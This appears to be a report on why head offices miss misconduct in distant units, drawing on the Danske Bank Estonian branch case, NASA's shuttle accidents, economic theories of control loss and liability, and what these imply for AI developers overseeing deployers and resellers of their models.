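# Why central compliance misses misconduct at the periphery, and what this means for monitoring downstream AI deployment

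## Head offices, branches, AI developers and their customers

Compliance is the work of making sure a company's people follow the law and the company's own rules. In a large company, many of those people work far from the head office that answers for them, in foreign branches, in local sales teams, or for agents who sell under the company's name. Investigators of corporate scandals have often found that misconduct in such places went on for years while head office had signs of it and explained them away. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models and sell access to them, have a related problem because their models are largely used inside products that other companies build and run. In this report, the *centre* is the head office or AI developer, and the *periphery* is the branches, agents or customer companies whose conduct it answers for.

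On 9 March 2010 the Executive Board of Danske Bank, the largest financial institution in Denmark, discussed the fact that its Estonian branch had a 30 per cent "market share" of Estonia's suspicious activity reports, the notices that banks send to the authorities when they suspect a customer of laundering money. According to minutes quoted in *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian branch* (2018), by Bruun & Hjejle, the law firm that later investigated for the bank, someone at the meeting attributed the high share to Danske Bank having higher standards than other banks in Estonia. A careful bank does file more reports than a careless one, but the branch also held much of the country's riskiest business, which could by itself explain the figure. Its share of all deposits held in Estonia by customers living abroad rose from 27 per cent in 2007 to 44 per cent at the end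 of 2013. The investigators examined about 6,200 customers, beginning with those who showed the most risk indicators, and judged the vast majority suspicious.

The AI case comes from Microsoft, which sells both cloud computing and AI services. In May 2025, after employees and the press had raised concerns about the Israeli military's use of its technology in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) reported that an internal review and fact-finding by an outside firm had found "no evidence" that the technology had harmed people or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms of service. In August the *Guardian* reported that a military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls gathered through mass surveillance. Microsoft opened a second review, this time of its own financial statements, internal documents and messages. In September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on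 ongoing Microsoft review* that these records supported parts of the newspaper's account, and that the company had shut off certain storage and AI services to a unit of the ministry. The records included information on how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands. The two reviews did not address quite the same question, and some of the evidence may have been new. Still, part of it seems likely to have been in Microsoft's books already at the time of the first review.

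### How a large company supervises its units

A banking group consists of a parent bank, its branches and its subsidiaries. A branch is legally part of the parent, whereas a subsidiary is a separate company that the parent owns. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, publishes *AML and CFT in banking*, a guide to anti-money-laundering and combating the financing of terrorism. The guide places the main responsibility for money-laundering risk on the board of directors. But directors typically meet a few times a year and hold other jobs. *The Three Lines Model*, from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), describes "two degrees of separation" between a company's owners and what goes on in it.

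Companies try to close that gap by dividing control among three "lines of defence". The first line is the business itself, so an account manager who takes on a new customer must also judge the risk that customer brings. Compliance and risk staff form the second line. They write the rules, monitor how the business units apply them, and challenge decisions that look wrong. Internal audit, the third line, tests whether all of this works and reports to the board. BIS notes that large international banks may employ both group and local compliance officers, so the second line may itself have two levels. Local officers can see the facts more directly, but they also work more closely with the colleagues whose business they scrutinise.

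The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) revised the "three lines of defence" model in July 2020 and dropped the word "defence", though investigators of bank scandals still use the older name. In the new version, the first and second lines are both management roles. A compliance officer who sets limits and makes policy is, in the IIA's words, "in the kitchen making sausages", and so cannot give an independent opinion of that work. Only internal audit can, and its independence depends on answering to the board, working without interference, and having unrestricted access to people, resources and data.

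Even so, the later lines work largely from what the first line has written down, so a reassuring account from a branch can pass through all of them. Bruun & Hjejle report that all three lines failed at Danske Bank, both in the branch and at group level. A whistleblowing channel lets employees bypass the ordinary reporting line. The warning that finally prompted Danske Bank's head office to act came from a whistleblower in the branch, who wrote in December 2013 to a member of the Executive Board and to staff in compliance and audit.

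Two routines produce most of the information that these lines handle. One is "know your customer" (KYC), the checks on who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. Rules that Estonia adopted in 2008 to carry out an EU directive required banks to make these checks on new customers, look harder at riskier ones, and keep comparing all customers' payments with what the bank knew of their business. If a timber merchant with a modest turnover suddenly receives millions from a shipping company, somebody at the bank should ask why.

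The other routine is the suspicious activity report. A bank that knew of money laundering, suspected it or had reasonable grounds to suspect it had to report the customer to the Financial Intelligence Unit, a law enforcement agency. It did not have to establish that a crime had taken place, and it could rarely have done so. A bank often sees only who paid its customer and whom its customer paid. The money may have come from several banks further back, where only the authorities can trace it, by questioning people and asking their counterparts abroad. The parts of a banking group also have to share their suspicions with each other. In November 2017 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international standards, revised them to clarify what information about suspicious transactions must be shared within a group.

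### From the end user to the developer

AI developers also have to decide when a suspicion is strong enough to report. In June 2025 OpenAI's abuse detection flagged the ChatGPT account of a person in Canada for "furtherance of violent activities". According to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026), the company considered telling the police, decided that the activity did not meet its threshold for doing so, and banned the account. In February 2026 the same person carried out an attack in the town of Tumbler Ridge that left eight people dead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police, the German broadcaster DW reported. OpenAI was dealing directly with the person who typed the messages in this case, but often it is not.

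Suppose a student asks a homework app to explain a chemical reaction. The student is the *end user*. The company behind the app is the *deployer*, which has built a product on a developer's model and offers it to others. Its software adds instructions to the student's question, perhaps about tone or the age of the audience, and sends everything through an *API*, the interface through which another company's software sends requests to a model and receives answers. The model runs on the developer's computers, and the answer comes back through the API. The developer has a contract with the app company and bills it, but may not know who the student is.

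The same question could pass through more companies before it reaches the model. The app company may rent the model from a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic generally has no access to what customers using its Claude models on these platforms send and receive. The app company may also buy from a *reseller*, a business that passes on direct access to a model, with or without the developer's permission. If there are several resellers in the chain, the developer, much like a bank in the middle of a payment chain, knows little about anyone beyond the company it deals with directly.

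Some companies also change the model. *Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of data, for instance to improve its legal drafting. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) call anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies someone else's model a "downstream developer". They point out that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 per cent of the original training, and that it can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data are harmless and nobody intends the effect. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which permits modifications, grew from just over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year, though not all of them will have modified a model. Williams and colleagues consider it unlikely that the original developer could predict or address the risks of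 every change.

How much a developer can do about such changes depends first on how it releases the model. With API access, the model stays on computers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, so one of them can in principle monitor requests and cut off a customer. With *open weights*, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learnt in training, and anyone can download them and run or alter the model on their own machines without sending requests to the developer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, lists monitoring, user verification and tiered access among its members' safeguards, and notes that providers of open-weight models may work differently from those that sell access through an API.

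A *usage policy* is the developer's list of what customers may not do with its models, and it forms part of the contract. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers people who use its own apps, businesses that use its API, customers of cloud platforms and authorised resellers, and the end users of other companies' products. Anthropic may warn, slow down, suspend or cut off those who break it. OpenAI has changed how much it checks in advance. The change history in its *Usage policies* (2026) shows that customers needed OpenAI's approval for their apps until October 2022. About two weeks after dropping that rule, OpenAI stopped requiring them to register their apps and turned to monitoring for violations instead. Under the rules in force since 20 November 2026, a business needs prior approval to give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models, but not to build a model into an app.

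Checks on end users fall mainly to the deployer. In the "Know your customer" section of *Safety best practices*, OpenAI advises deployers to make users register and log in, and says that asking for a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further. It also recommends, but does not require, that deployers attach a safety identifier to each request, which is a code that distinguishes end users without revealing who they are. Much of what banks would call the first line of defence is therefore outside the AI developer's own company.

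### What counts as misconduct

In some of the bank cases, customers launder money and branch staff let it through or even help. In others, staff cheat the customers, as at the American bank Wells Fargo, where employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts that customers had not asked for.

On the AI side, an end user may put a model to a prohibited use, such as writing malware or running a scam, through a product whose maker is unaware of the misuse. A deployer may also offer an unsafe product. Anthropic, for example, requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI and sets additional rules for products that serve minors, so a company can break Anthropic's policy even if none of its users means harm. Resellers may sell access to customers whom the developer or the law has barred. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes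 a network of resellers that illegally sells access to leading American models to China.

Money laundering is a crime, and public authorities look for it. But AI developers' usage policies forbid much that is lawful in many places, such as real-money gambling (OpenAI) and erotic chat (Anthropic). The developer may be the only party with any reason to enforce rules against such conduct.

### Three questions for every case

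Cases as different as these need a common set of questions:

1. What information reached the centre?
2. Who gained from not acting on it?
3. Which warnings did people at the centre discount, and on what grounds?

The kind of remedy that could help depends on whether a warning reached the centre. If it didn't, the centre needs better reporting or more access. More data will change little if the warning arrived and somebody explained it away. The Microsoft case has elements of both. The company held telling records of its own, but the *Guardian*'s sources had information that, according to Smith, Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

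The gain in the second question can be a bribe, but it can also be a branch's profit, a manager's bonus or the revenue from a large customer. Sometimes it is only the comfort of not reopening a matter that everyone regards as settled.

Hindsight can distort the answer to the third question. Investigators know the outcome, so they pick out the warnings that came true, but a head office also receives many that come to nothing. It is fairer to ask what explanation people gave at the time and whether they tested it. In March 2010, someone at Danske Bank could have compared the branch's share of suspicious activity reports with its share of high-risk customers. The minutes that Bruun & Hjejle quote contain no such comparison.

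The main reason to doubt the comparison between banks and AI developers is that a bank owns its branches, while a developer does not own its deployers. A bank's head office can read a branch's files, replace its managers, send in auditors and close it down, and it bears the legal consequences of what the branch does. A deployer is an independent customer with its own trade secrets and users. The developer has only the rights in its contract, and a customer who finds the monitoring intrusive can move to a competitor. Findings about branches may therefore overstate what an AI developer could have known or done. But ownership makes less difference than this suggests. Danske Bank owned its Estonian branch but had no clear view of it, as the branch ran on a separate IT platform outside the group's monitoring. Banks also supervise parties they do not own. In 2013, another bank that cleared the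 Estonian branch's dollar payments under a contract ended the relationship over money-laundering concerns, months before the whistleblower wrote to head office in Copenhagen.

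## Theories of why information fails to reach the centre

The bank that cleared the Estonian branch's dollar payments acted on its concerns before the branch's owner did. Economists, lawyers and sociologists have tried to explain how a head office can know or do so little about a unit it owns. In some of their theories, the centre cannot see what its branches do, and in others it misreads the signs or prefers not to look.

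### Loss from layer to layer

In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Williamson (1967) argued that loss of control limits how large firms can grow. A manager has limited attention, so subordinates carry out only some fraction of what the manager wants. Their subordinates carry out a fraction of that, and so on down the hierarchy. The losses compound, and beyond a certain firm size they outweigh the gain from adding staff.

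The same arithmetic can describe reports going up. Suppose a branch employee knows 100 things that head office ought to know, and that the branch manager, the country head, the regional head and the head of the division each pass on 80% of those they hear about. The number left falls to 80, then 64, then 51, then 41, even though nobody has lied. With eight layers, about 17 would arrive.

The formula is too simple because it assumes that every layer loses the same share of information and that every item is equally likely to be lost, whereas real managers choose what to pass on. If each of four layers forwarded 95% of the reassuring items but only 60% of the worrying ones, 81% of the reassuring items would reach head office, compared with 13% of the worrying ones. If the branch started with equal numbers of both, head office would receive about six reassuring items for every worrying one.

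Part of a manager's job is to leave things out, because a head office could not read every item from 200 branches. Managers can also add information. A regional head who sees several branches may notice a pattern that no single branch could, and the formula does not account for information added in this way.

It also assumes a single chain, while most large companies have more than one. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* uses a later version of Williamson's model to simulate organisations with three to eleven levels, and explores the effects of a second parallel hierarchy, mentoring, and closer ties between managers and their direct subordinates. A second chain could help a good deal. If compliance staff also lost 20% of the items at each of four steps, independently of the business managers, about 65% would arrive by at least one route. But if both chains start from the branch's own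 records, and those records hold only 20 of the 100 items, at most 20 can reach the centre, however many chains there are.

Extra layers of hierarchy do not always weaken control. If employees cannot tell when someone is checking their work, the number of layers need not limit the size of the firm, which is an argument for surprise inspections.

If information is lost mainly as it passes between layers, warnings should be missing from the files at the top, and more often in companies with longer reporting chains. Danske Bank does not fit this neatly, because the figure showing the Estonian branch's high share of suspicious activity reports reached the Executive Board intact. Loss between layers may explain why the board did not hear other things, but not how it interpreted that figure.

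### The right to decide and the knowledge to do it

A head office may also lose control of decisions even when no messages are lost. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). Head office can always overrule a branch, but it usually will not if the branch knows much more and their goals are not very different, because an uninformed order could turn out worse than the branch's proposal.

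Their model has a principal, who is in charge, and an agent, who works for the principal. They face several possible projects that look alike at first, some of them bad for both. Each side can spend effort on finding out what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. The principal's favourite project brings a profit of *B*, and the agent's favourite brings the principal an expected *αB*, where *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far their interests coincide. Before subtracting the cost of finding out, the principal can expect:

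*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

The first term covers cases where the principal knows enough to choose, and the second covers cases where only the agent does and the principal approves the agent's proposal without examining it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *B* is 100, *E* is 0.3, *e* is 0.8 and *α* is 0.5. Head office then makes an informed choice 30% of the time. It approves whatever the branch proposes 56% of the time, so the branch makes most of the decisions despite having no formal authority. In the remaining 14% of cases, neither side knows enough and nothing happens.

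Head office checks less when it has more trust, because being informed is then worth less. In this example, an informed head office gets 100 and an uninformed one 40, so being informed is worth 60. If *α* were 0.9, it would be worth only 28. Checking less is reasonable when the trust is deserved. Aghion and Tirole take *α* as given, but a real head office has to estimate it. If it overestimates *α*, it will also do less of the checking that could correct the mistake.

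Two further results from the model bear on misconduct. First, the best-run firm is always overloaded, meaning that it has more subordinates than its managers can supervise well. Overload makes the managers' promise not to interfere believable, which encourages subordinates to take the initiative. A head office that cannot keep up with its branches is therefore not necessarily badly run. Second, when interests differ enough, a subordinate does better by withholding information, because an informed boss might overrule the plan. An agent whom nobody can overrule does not have this reason to withhold information. A developer that can suspend access to its AI model gives a company building on it a reason to keep quiet, even though the company may look independent.

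Aghion and Tirole's model is about new and uncertain choices, so it does not fit every kind of misconduct. They contrast it with models of monitoring, in which both sides know beforehand that acts such as embezzlement are wrong, and closer supervision simply makes people behave better. Their model applies better to a branch deciding whether to build a business on foreign customers than to a cashier who steals.

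To test the theory, they suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, while allowing for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. It would count against the theory if a head office with good information of its own kept approving proposals that plainly hurt it.

### Pay for what can be measured

Some information never enters the chain because nobody has a reason to produce it. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain why employers often pay a fixed salary even where they could measure output and pay for it. Most jobs consist of several tasks, and pay affects how workers divide their attention among them as well as how hard they work. Critics of paying teachers by test results argue that teachers will neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking. Teachers may also cheat, as one in South Carolina did in 1989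 when she gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

Their proof uses a building contractor with two tasks. The client can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. The client values both, and the job is worth nothing to the client without the unmeasured one. The contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and does not mind how to divide it between the tasks. Any bonus for finishing on time therefore leads the contractor to put all the effort into speed. The best contract pays a fixed sum, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

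The same reasoning applies to an account manager who both sells and checks customers. On a flat salary, the manager might willingly work 40 hours a week and spend 10 of them on checks. A commission on sales means the manager loses potential income for each hour spent checking, so the manager may work 45 hours and spend none of them on checks. The neglected duties include recording awkward facts about customers.

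Such a complete switch depends on the assumption that both tasks are equally tiring per hour. The effect also depends on whether the tasks interfere with each other. If learning about a customer's business makes it easier to sell to that customer, a commission discourages the checks less and can even encourage them.

Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. The three lines of defence model is only partly consistent with this advice, since account managers still do both kinds of task.

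The theory also covers parties that the centre does not own. In the fast-food chains used as an example, franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profit. In the model, an independent contractor spends no time on a task that benefits only the principal. A deployer's checks on its end users could be such a task if only the developer gains from them.

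If pay causes the neglect, it should be worse in branches with large sales bonuses, and it should ease when a company moves to flat salaries without changing its reporting lines. Sales targets like those at Wells Fargo are an obvious place to test this. If staff on flat pay skipped just as many checks, something other than pay would have to explain the neglect.

### Warnings that come to seem normal

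Sometimes everybody has the information but accepts the risk it reveals. In January 1986 NASA lost the space shuttle *Challenger* after rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. The seals had shown damage on earlier flights. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that people at NASA knew about this damage but had come to regard it as an acceptable risk, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. She rejected the common explanation that managers had hidden the danger to keep to the launch schedule.

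In *System Effects*, Vaughan describes how NASA engineers came to discount warning signs about the shuttle. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with less or none, and engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Others came so often that engineers took them as a sign that the machine was working as expected. Each safe return reinforced the belief that the shuttle could fly with the fault. NASA did stop flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but its schedule and budget left little time or money to study ambiguous ones fully.

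Supervisors failed to break the pattern because of what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, "the way that organization structure and information dependence obscured problem seriousness". NASA had a four-stage review before each launch, open to all and meant to be adversarial. But the reviewers depended on the project groups for their data and analysis, so each stage built on the conclusion of the one below. The internal safety staff relied for money and authority on the organisation they supervised, and could not run their own tests. An outside safety panel was independent but visited rarely.

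Vaughan ended her 1996 book by predicting another accident. In February 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up during its return to Earth because insulating foam had damaged its wing at launch. Foam had hit the shuttle on earlier missions too, and NASA had come to accept it. Vaughan's prediction is impressive for a theory of this sort. The investigators also found that the accident's organisational causes closely matched those of the first. Their finding is not fully independent support for her theory, since they had taken her on as a researcher and she wrote a chapter of their report (Vaughan 2006, *NASA Revisited*).

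Standards at a bank could slip in the same way. A year without action from the supervisory authority can reassure managers much as a safe landing reassured engineers, and the remark that Danske Bank's share of reports showed its high standards sounds like a warning reinterpreted as good news. But money launderers, unlike rubber seals, try to look harmless, so they can fool even people who have not relaxed their standards.

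Explanations based on the normalisation of deviance need a test, because otherwise one could call almost any missed warning "normalised". Where deviance has become normal, the records should show people discussing the practice openly and accepting a little more of it each time. Staff with no stake in the outcome should also believe the practice is safe. Private messages in which managers call it dangerous while assuring others that it is safe would count against this explanation.

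### When it is costly to know

The explanations so far do not require anyone at the centre to want ignorance. In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen showed how the law itself could make ignorance attractive. Under strict vicarious liability, a company pays for its employees' wrongdoing whatever it did to prevent it. Monitoring saves the company money by discouraging some wrongdoing, but it also makes the authorities more likely to find out about the rest. If the second effect is large enough, the company does better by monitoring less.

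Arlen and Kraakman's *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997) built on this by separating two kinds of measure. *Preventive* measures, such as financial controls or higher pay for managers who obey the law, make wrongdoing harder or less rewarding without changing the chance that the authorities detect it. *Policing* measures, such as monitoring, investigating and reporting, raise that chance. Strict liability gives a company good reason to take preventive measures but may discourage it from policing.

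The centre's choice can be written as an inequality. It looks when

**liability avoided > cost of monitoring + revenue lost + added liability from knowing**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that misconduct in a branch would bring a fine of 200 million, and the authorities have a 10% chance of finding it in a given year. The expected liability is 20 million. Monitoring would stop three-quarters of the misconduct and so avoid 15 million. It would cost 4 million, and the branch would lose another 8 million in revenue from customers it has to turn away. The centre monitors because the 15 million it avoids is more than the total cost of 12 million.

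Monitoring also leaves alerts, emails and reports that the authorities may later read. If these raise the chance of detecting the remaining quarter from 10% to 20%, and the fine for that quarter is 50 million, they add 5 million to the expected liability. The right-hand side is now 17 million, so the centre does better not to monitor.

| Invented case, in millions a year | Liability avoided | Cost of monitoring | Revenue lost | Added liability from knowing | Does it pay to look? |
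|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files do not help the authorities | 15 | 4 | 8 | 0 | Yes, by 3 |
| Files raise the chance of detection to 20% | 15 | 4 | 8 | 5 | No, by 2 |
| Same, but companies that monitor pay half the fine | 15 | 4 | 8 | 0 | Yes, by 3 |
| Files raise the chance of detection to 50% | 15 | 4 | 8 | 20 | No, by 17 |
| Same, with all fines doubled | 30 | 4 | 8 | 40 | No, by 22 |

The last two rows show the perverse effect. Once knowing about misconduct adds more liability than monitoring avoids, a higher fine makes the centre even less willing to monitor.

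Arlen and Kraakman propose a high penalty, reduced for companies that carry out their duties to monitor, investigate and report. Even the reduced penalty would equal the harm divided by the probability of detection. A company that caused harm of 5 million and had a one-in-ten chance of being caught would pay 50 million when caught, so on average it would pay for all the harm it caused.

The reduction has to be large because a company that reports itself raises the chance of detection to 100%. In the example, the 50 million fine would have to fall by nine-tenths for reporting to cost the company nothing extra. The American sentencing guidelines of 1991 reduced fines for companies with compliance programmes, but Arlen and Kraakman judged that they still gave companies too little reason to monitor and report. Arlen (2022) still argues that enforcement policy should induce companies to detect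 misconduct, report it and hand over evidence.

The inequality treats the centre as a single decision-maker, but the decision to investigate a profitable branch is made by managers who may earn a bonus on this year's revenue and leave before any fine arrives. Such managers give more weight to the revenue and less to the avoided liability. An AI developer deciding whether to examine a customer's traffic weighs the same four things, although the law that would determine its liability is much newer than banking law.

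If liability deters companies from looking for misconduct, we would expect them to spend freely on training, written policies and screening new customers, but little on investigations. We would also expect them to investigate more once the law rewards them for it. A company that investigated energetically even though its findings could only increase its fines would be evidence against the theory.

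### Could not see, or preferred not to?

People can prefer not to know about misconduct without consciously deciding to avoid it. Arlen and Kornhauser (2022), in *Battle for our Souls*, draw on psychological evidence that people make most decisions intuitively. A compliance officer may lose interest in a profitable branch without working out the consequences of finding something there. Investigators who look only for a written order not to investigate will therefore miss much of this avoidance.

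A more useful question is what the centre did when it could easily get information. While *Columbia* was still in orbit, worried engineers asked for satellite pictures of the damaged area. Managers turned the request down. They had concluded, without adequate data, that the foam strike would only require repairs after landing. Their refusal fits Vaughan's account, because managers who already believed there was no danger would see no point in a picture. It also fits a reluctance to learn something that could disrupt the schedule. To help distinguish these explanations, one would want to know whether the same managers also refused easily obtained information when it could not have been unwelcome.

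Poor reporting lines are unlikely to be the whole explanation if head office queries a small overspend within a month but asks nothing for years about a branch's unusually high profits. Some of this difference in attention could be innocent, since costs are easier to measure than customers' honesty. The comparison is most informative when the overspend and the profits appear in the same report.

Changes over time also help show whether the centre was unable or unwilling to see misconduct. It had probably been unable if warnings start to reach the top and lead to action after the company removes a reporting layer or gives auditors direct access to a branch's data. It had probably been unwilling if its tools stay the same and investigations increase only after the law begins to reward self-reporting. Requests to discuss a matter by phone instead of in writing also suggest unwillingness, though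 people make them for ordinary reasons too.

The hardest cases are those in which the centre caused its own lack of information. A company may decide to save money by leaving a branch outside its monitoring system or keeping its compliance team small. Some years later, its managers can honestly say that they cannot see what the branch is doing. The evidence about motive lies in the earlier decision: who proposed the saving, what they knew about the branch's business at the time, and whether anybody objected.

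## Danske Bank's Estonian branch and the group systems that did not cover it

In 2007 Danske Bank completed its purchase of Finland's Sampo Bank, which owned a small bank in each of the three Baltic countries. It planned to move these banks onto the group's IT platform, but dropped the plan in August 2008 because the move would cost too much and take up too much capacity. That decision left the Estonian branch outside the group's monitoring systems. Bruun & Hjejle report that the bank recognised at the time that it would have to do more on compliance as a result. Denmark's financial supervisory authority (Danish FSA, 2019) found that the bank never made up for the decision with stronger risk management.

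### A small branch with profitable customers

The customers who caused the scandal lived outside Estonia or had foreign companies or owners, and a separate group of staff looked after them. This "non-resident portfolio" existed before Danske took over. One of the branch's predecessors had built up a Russian clientele in the 1990s and opened an office in Moscow in 1997. From 2007 to 2015 the portfolio had about 10,000 customers in total, with 3,000 to 4,000 at any one time until it began to shrink. The portfolio made up 2 to 4% of the branch's customers and about 40% of the value of its payments.

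About EUR 200 billion, including legitimate payments, came into these customers' accounts from outside and went out again. Bruun & Hjejle expected a large part of it to be suspicious but gave no estimate, because a customer who makes some suspicious payments may also make legitimate ones.

The portfolio's share of the branch's profit before credit losses rose from 49% in 2007 to 99% in 2013. Its share of the branch's profit before tax, which accounts for credit losses, was 76% in 2013. The branch held about 0.5% of the group's assets but earned 2.1% of the group's profit before credit losses that year.

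The non-resident portfolio was most of the business for the branch's managers but a minor source of income for Copenhagen, and the bank's leaders later argued that they had to rely largely on the control system for so small a unit. Profit probably explains the branch's conduct better than head office's. But the high profits were also a possible warning sign. In May 2011 the Board of Directors saw slides showing that the branch's return on equity before loan losses had risen from 45% in 2007 to 58% in 2010. The slides did not mention the non-resident portfolio, which was the source of the high return.

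### Who investigated, and how

Danske Bank's board commissioned two investigations in December 2017, one into the customers and one into who at the bank had known what. For the second, Bruun & Hjejle reviewed over 12,000 documents, searched more than eight million emails and other items, and held 74 interviews with 49 people.

Bruun & Hjejle does not call its investigation "impartial" because the Association of Danish Law Firms reserves that word for investigators who do not regularly advise the company under investigation, and the firm advises Danske Bank on other matters. It says it still followed the association's principles for impartial investigations. During the investigation, the firm also drafted the bank's replies to the Danish supervisor, and the bank's compliance staff and outside accountants did much of the work on customers.

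Bruun & Hjejle found that the Board of Directors, its chairman and the chief executive had not breached their legal duties. The firm criticised several head-office departments but kept its assessments of other individuals private. The dated letters, minutes and emails it cites deserve more weight than these conclusions, especially as many of them embarrass the bank, which was the firm's client. The investigators understood events at head office better than those in the branch, and had more information about the years from 2013 than about earlier ones.

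### What Copenhagen had to go on

Many of the branch's customer files were in Estonian or Russian. The branch generally had no automatic screening of incoming payments. Account managers monitored activity by hand, and each had so many customers that internal auditors later called effective monitoring "in fact impossible".

Head office relied instead on reports, which were mostly favorable. Group Internal Audit rated the branch's money-laundering controls "satisfactory" in 2008, the second-best of five grades. It gave them the middle grade in 2011, after finding several gaps in the paperwork. In November 2012 it gave the best of four grades and recommended no improvements. In August 2013, after an audit led by local staff, it gave the second-best grade. The compliance department's risk overviews were also largely green.

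The Danish FSA found that the branch's compliance and audit staff, its second and third lines of defence, in practice reported to the head of the branch, whose business they were checking. One person's influence could therefore weaken all three lines. The bank's leaders argued that all three were unlikely to fail at once, which would be right if the lines failed independently. For example, if each line missed a problem one time in ten, all three would miss it only one time in a thousand.

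Some facts about the branch did reach the group's leadership. After a visit in May 2012, the group's compliance staff reported that the branch did not screen incoming payments, and that this "might be one of the focus areas going forward". Similar statements went to the Executive Board, which runs the bank from day to day, and to the Board of Directors in 2013. The compliance department reported the lack of screening but did not treat it as urgent.

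### The warnings of 2007

In June 2007, months after Danske Bank took over the Estonian bank, the Russian central bank wrote to the Danish supervisor about the Estonian bank's non-resident customers. It described transactions "of doubtful origin" worth billions of roubles a month, and named tax evasion and money laundering as possible purposes. The Danish supervisor forwarded the letter to Danske Bank's Executive Board. The Executive Board and the Board of Directors both had it on their agendas on 7 August and heard that the bank would investigate internally.

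On 27 August the legal and compliance departments replied to the Danish supervisor that a recent Estonian inspection had produced no "material observations". The Estonian supervisor had issued its inspection report, in Estonian, eleven days earlier. It considered the bank's written rules mostly adequate, but found that the checks on non-resident customers fell short of international practice and that the bank had underestimated the risks. Bruun & Hjejle write that it "would have been more correct to conclude the opposite" of what the departments told the Danish supervisor. The compliance department received an English summary of the report on 20 September, more than three weeks after the reply.

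The matter then faded, which must have seemed reasonable at the time. Local auditors said they had found nothing significant, and the Estonian bank reported closing 597 non-resident accounts. After a follow-up inspection in 2009, the Estonian supervisor wrote that staff attitudes had "improved considerably", though some customer files still did not meet the legal requirements.

By 2010, reassurance had replaced the earlier warning. When the Executive Board discussed the branch's suspicious activity reports in March, one person worried about the many Russian transfers and was told that the Russian central bank had been asked and had agreed to them. Thomas Borgen, the board member then responsible for the Baltics and later chief executive, said he had come across nothing that gave cause for concern. Bruun & Hjejle found no information about his basis for saying so. In September, board members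 took further comfort from the Russian central bank's approval of a Danske office in Moscow, though that approval had no bearing on whether the branch's customers were honest.

### Supervisors ask again

In 2012 the Estonian supervisor told its Danish counterpart that it was worried about the number of high-risk customers at the branch. The Danish supervisor asked Danske Bank about this, and the bank's legal and compliance departments replied with information from the branch. The Danish supervisor thought the answer too general and asked for more. The bank sent a longer description of the branch's procedures, again without an independent check by head office, and the supervisor provisionally accepted it.

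That October two members of the Executive Board approved a memo that let the branch keep offering currency trading to non-resident customers whose finances it had not seen. One of them wrote on the memo by hand, "What is the motivation for these customers opening an account with Sampo?" This was the right question, because a company registered in London and owned from Moscow has no obvious need for a bank in Tallinn. The other member suggested looking at the auditors' work, which was reassuring at that point.

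In 2013, a new Russian warning listed particular customers. A member of the group compliance department emailed branch management that the bank "cannot risk any new orders in the AML [anti-money-laundering] area", which strongly hinted that a reassuring answer would be welcome. Danske Bank was applying to open a branch in New York, and the Danish supervisor had vouched for its controls to the American authorities.

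In April the branch's managers met the Estonian supervisor and wrote the minutes themselves. The minutes said that the branch's rules met the requirements, and the supervisor added to that sentence that the branch's appetite for risk looked above average for Estonia. Danske's legal department sent the minutes to the Danish supervisor as evidence that all was well. By then the Danish supervisor was relying on Danske Bank and the Estonian supervisor. Danske Bank was relying on the branch and its auditors, and the Estonian supervisor was relying largely on documents from the branch. The NASA launch reviews that Vaughan studied relied on one another in the same way.

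### Customers of customers

A few of the non-resident customers ran payments businesses. These "intermediaries", which no authority regulated, used their accounts at the branch to move money for their own clients in Russia and other former Soviet states. The branch did not know who those clients were, and it could have checked an intermediary thoroughly without learning anything about the person whose money was moving.

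A branch memo of October 2013 describes a service for ten intermediaries whose Russian clients wanted to move money abroad. The branch bought Russian government bonds and carried out currency trades with the intermediary, so that the client could move the money through a securities deal instead of the usual international payment from a Russian bank. According to the memo, this was faster, cheaper and more reliable for the client, and highly profitable for the branch.

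The memo also warned that the branch did not fully know the end clients and that outsiders might think it was helping capital flee Russia. An earlier draft had added that the service could therefore be used for money laundering, but a member of branch management had those words removed. The deletion counts against the idea that everyone at the branch had come to see the practice as normal, because at least one person had written down the danger and another did not want it mentioned in the memo.

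### A partner bank leaves

The branch could not make dollar payments by itself, so it used *correspondent banks*, which process payments for another bank in a currency or country that it cannot access directly. The correspondent bank that left in 2013 first contacted a member of Danske's Executive Board that June. This warning came from a bank that had nothing to gain from the portfolio's profits and could itself get into trouble for handling the payments.

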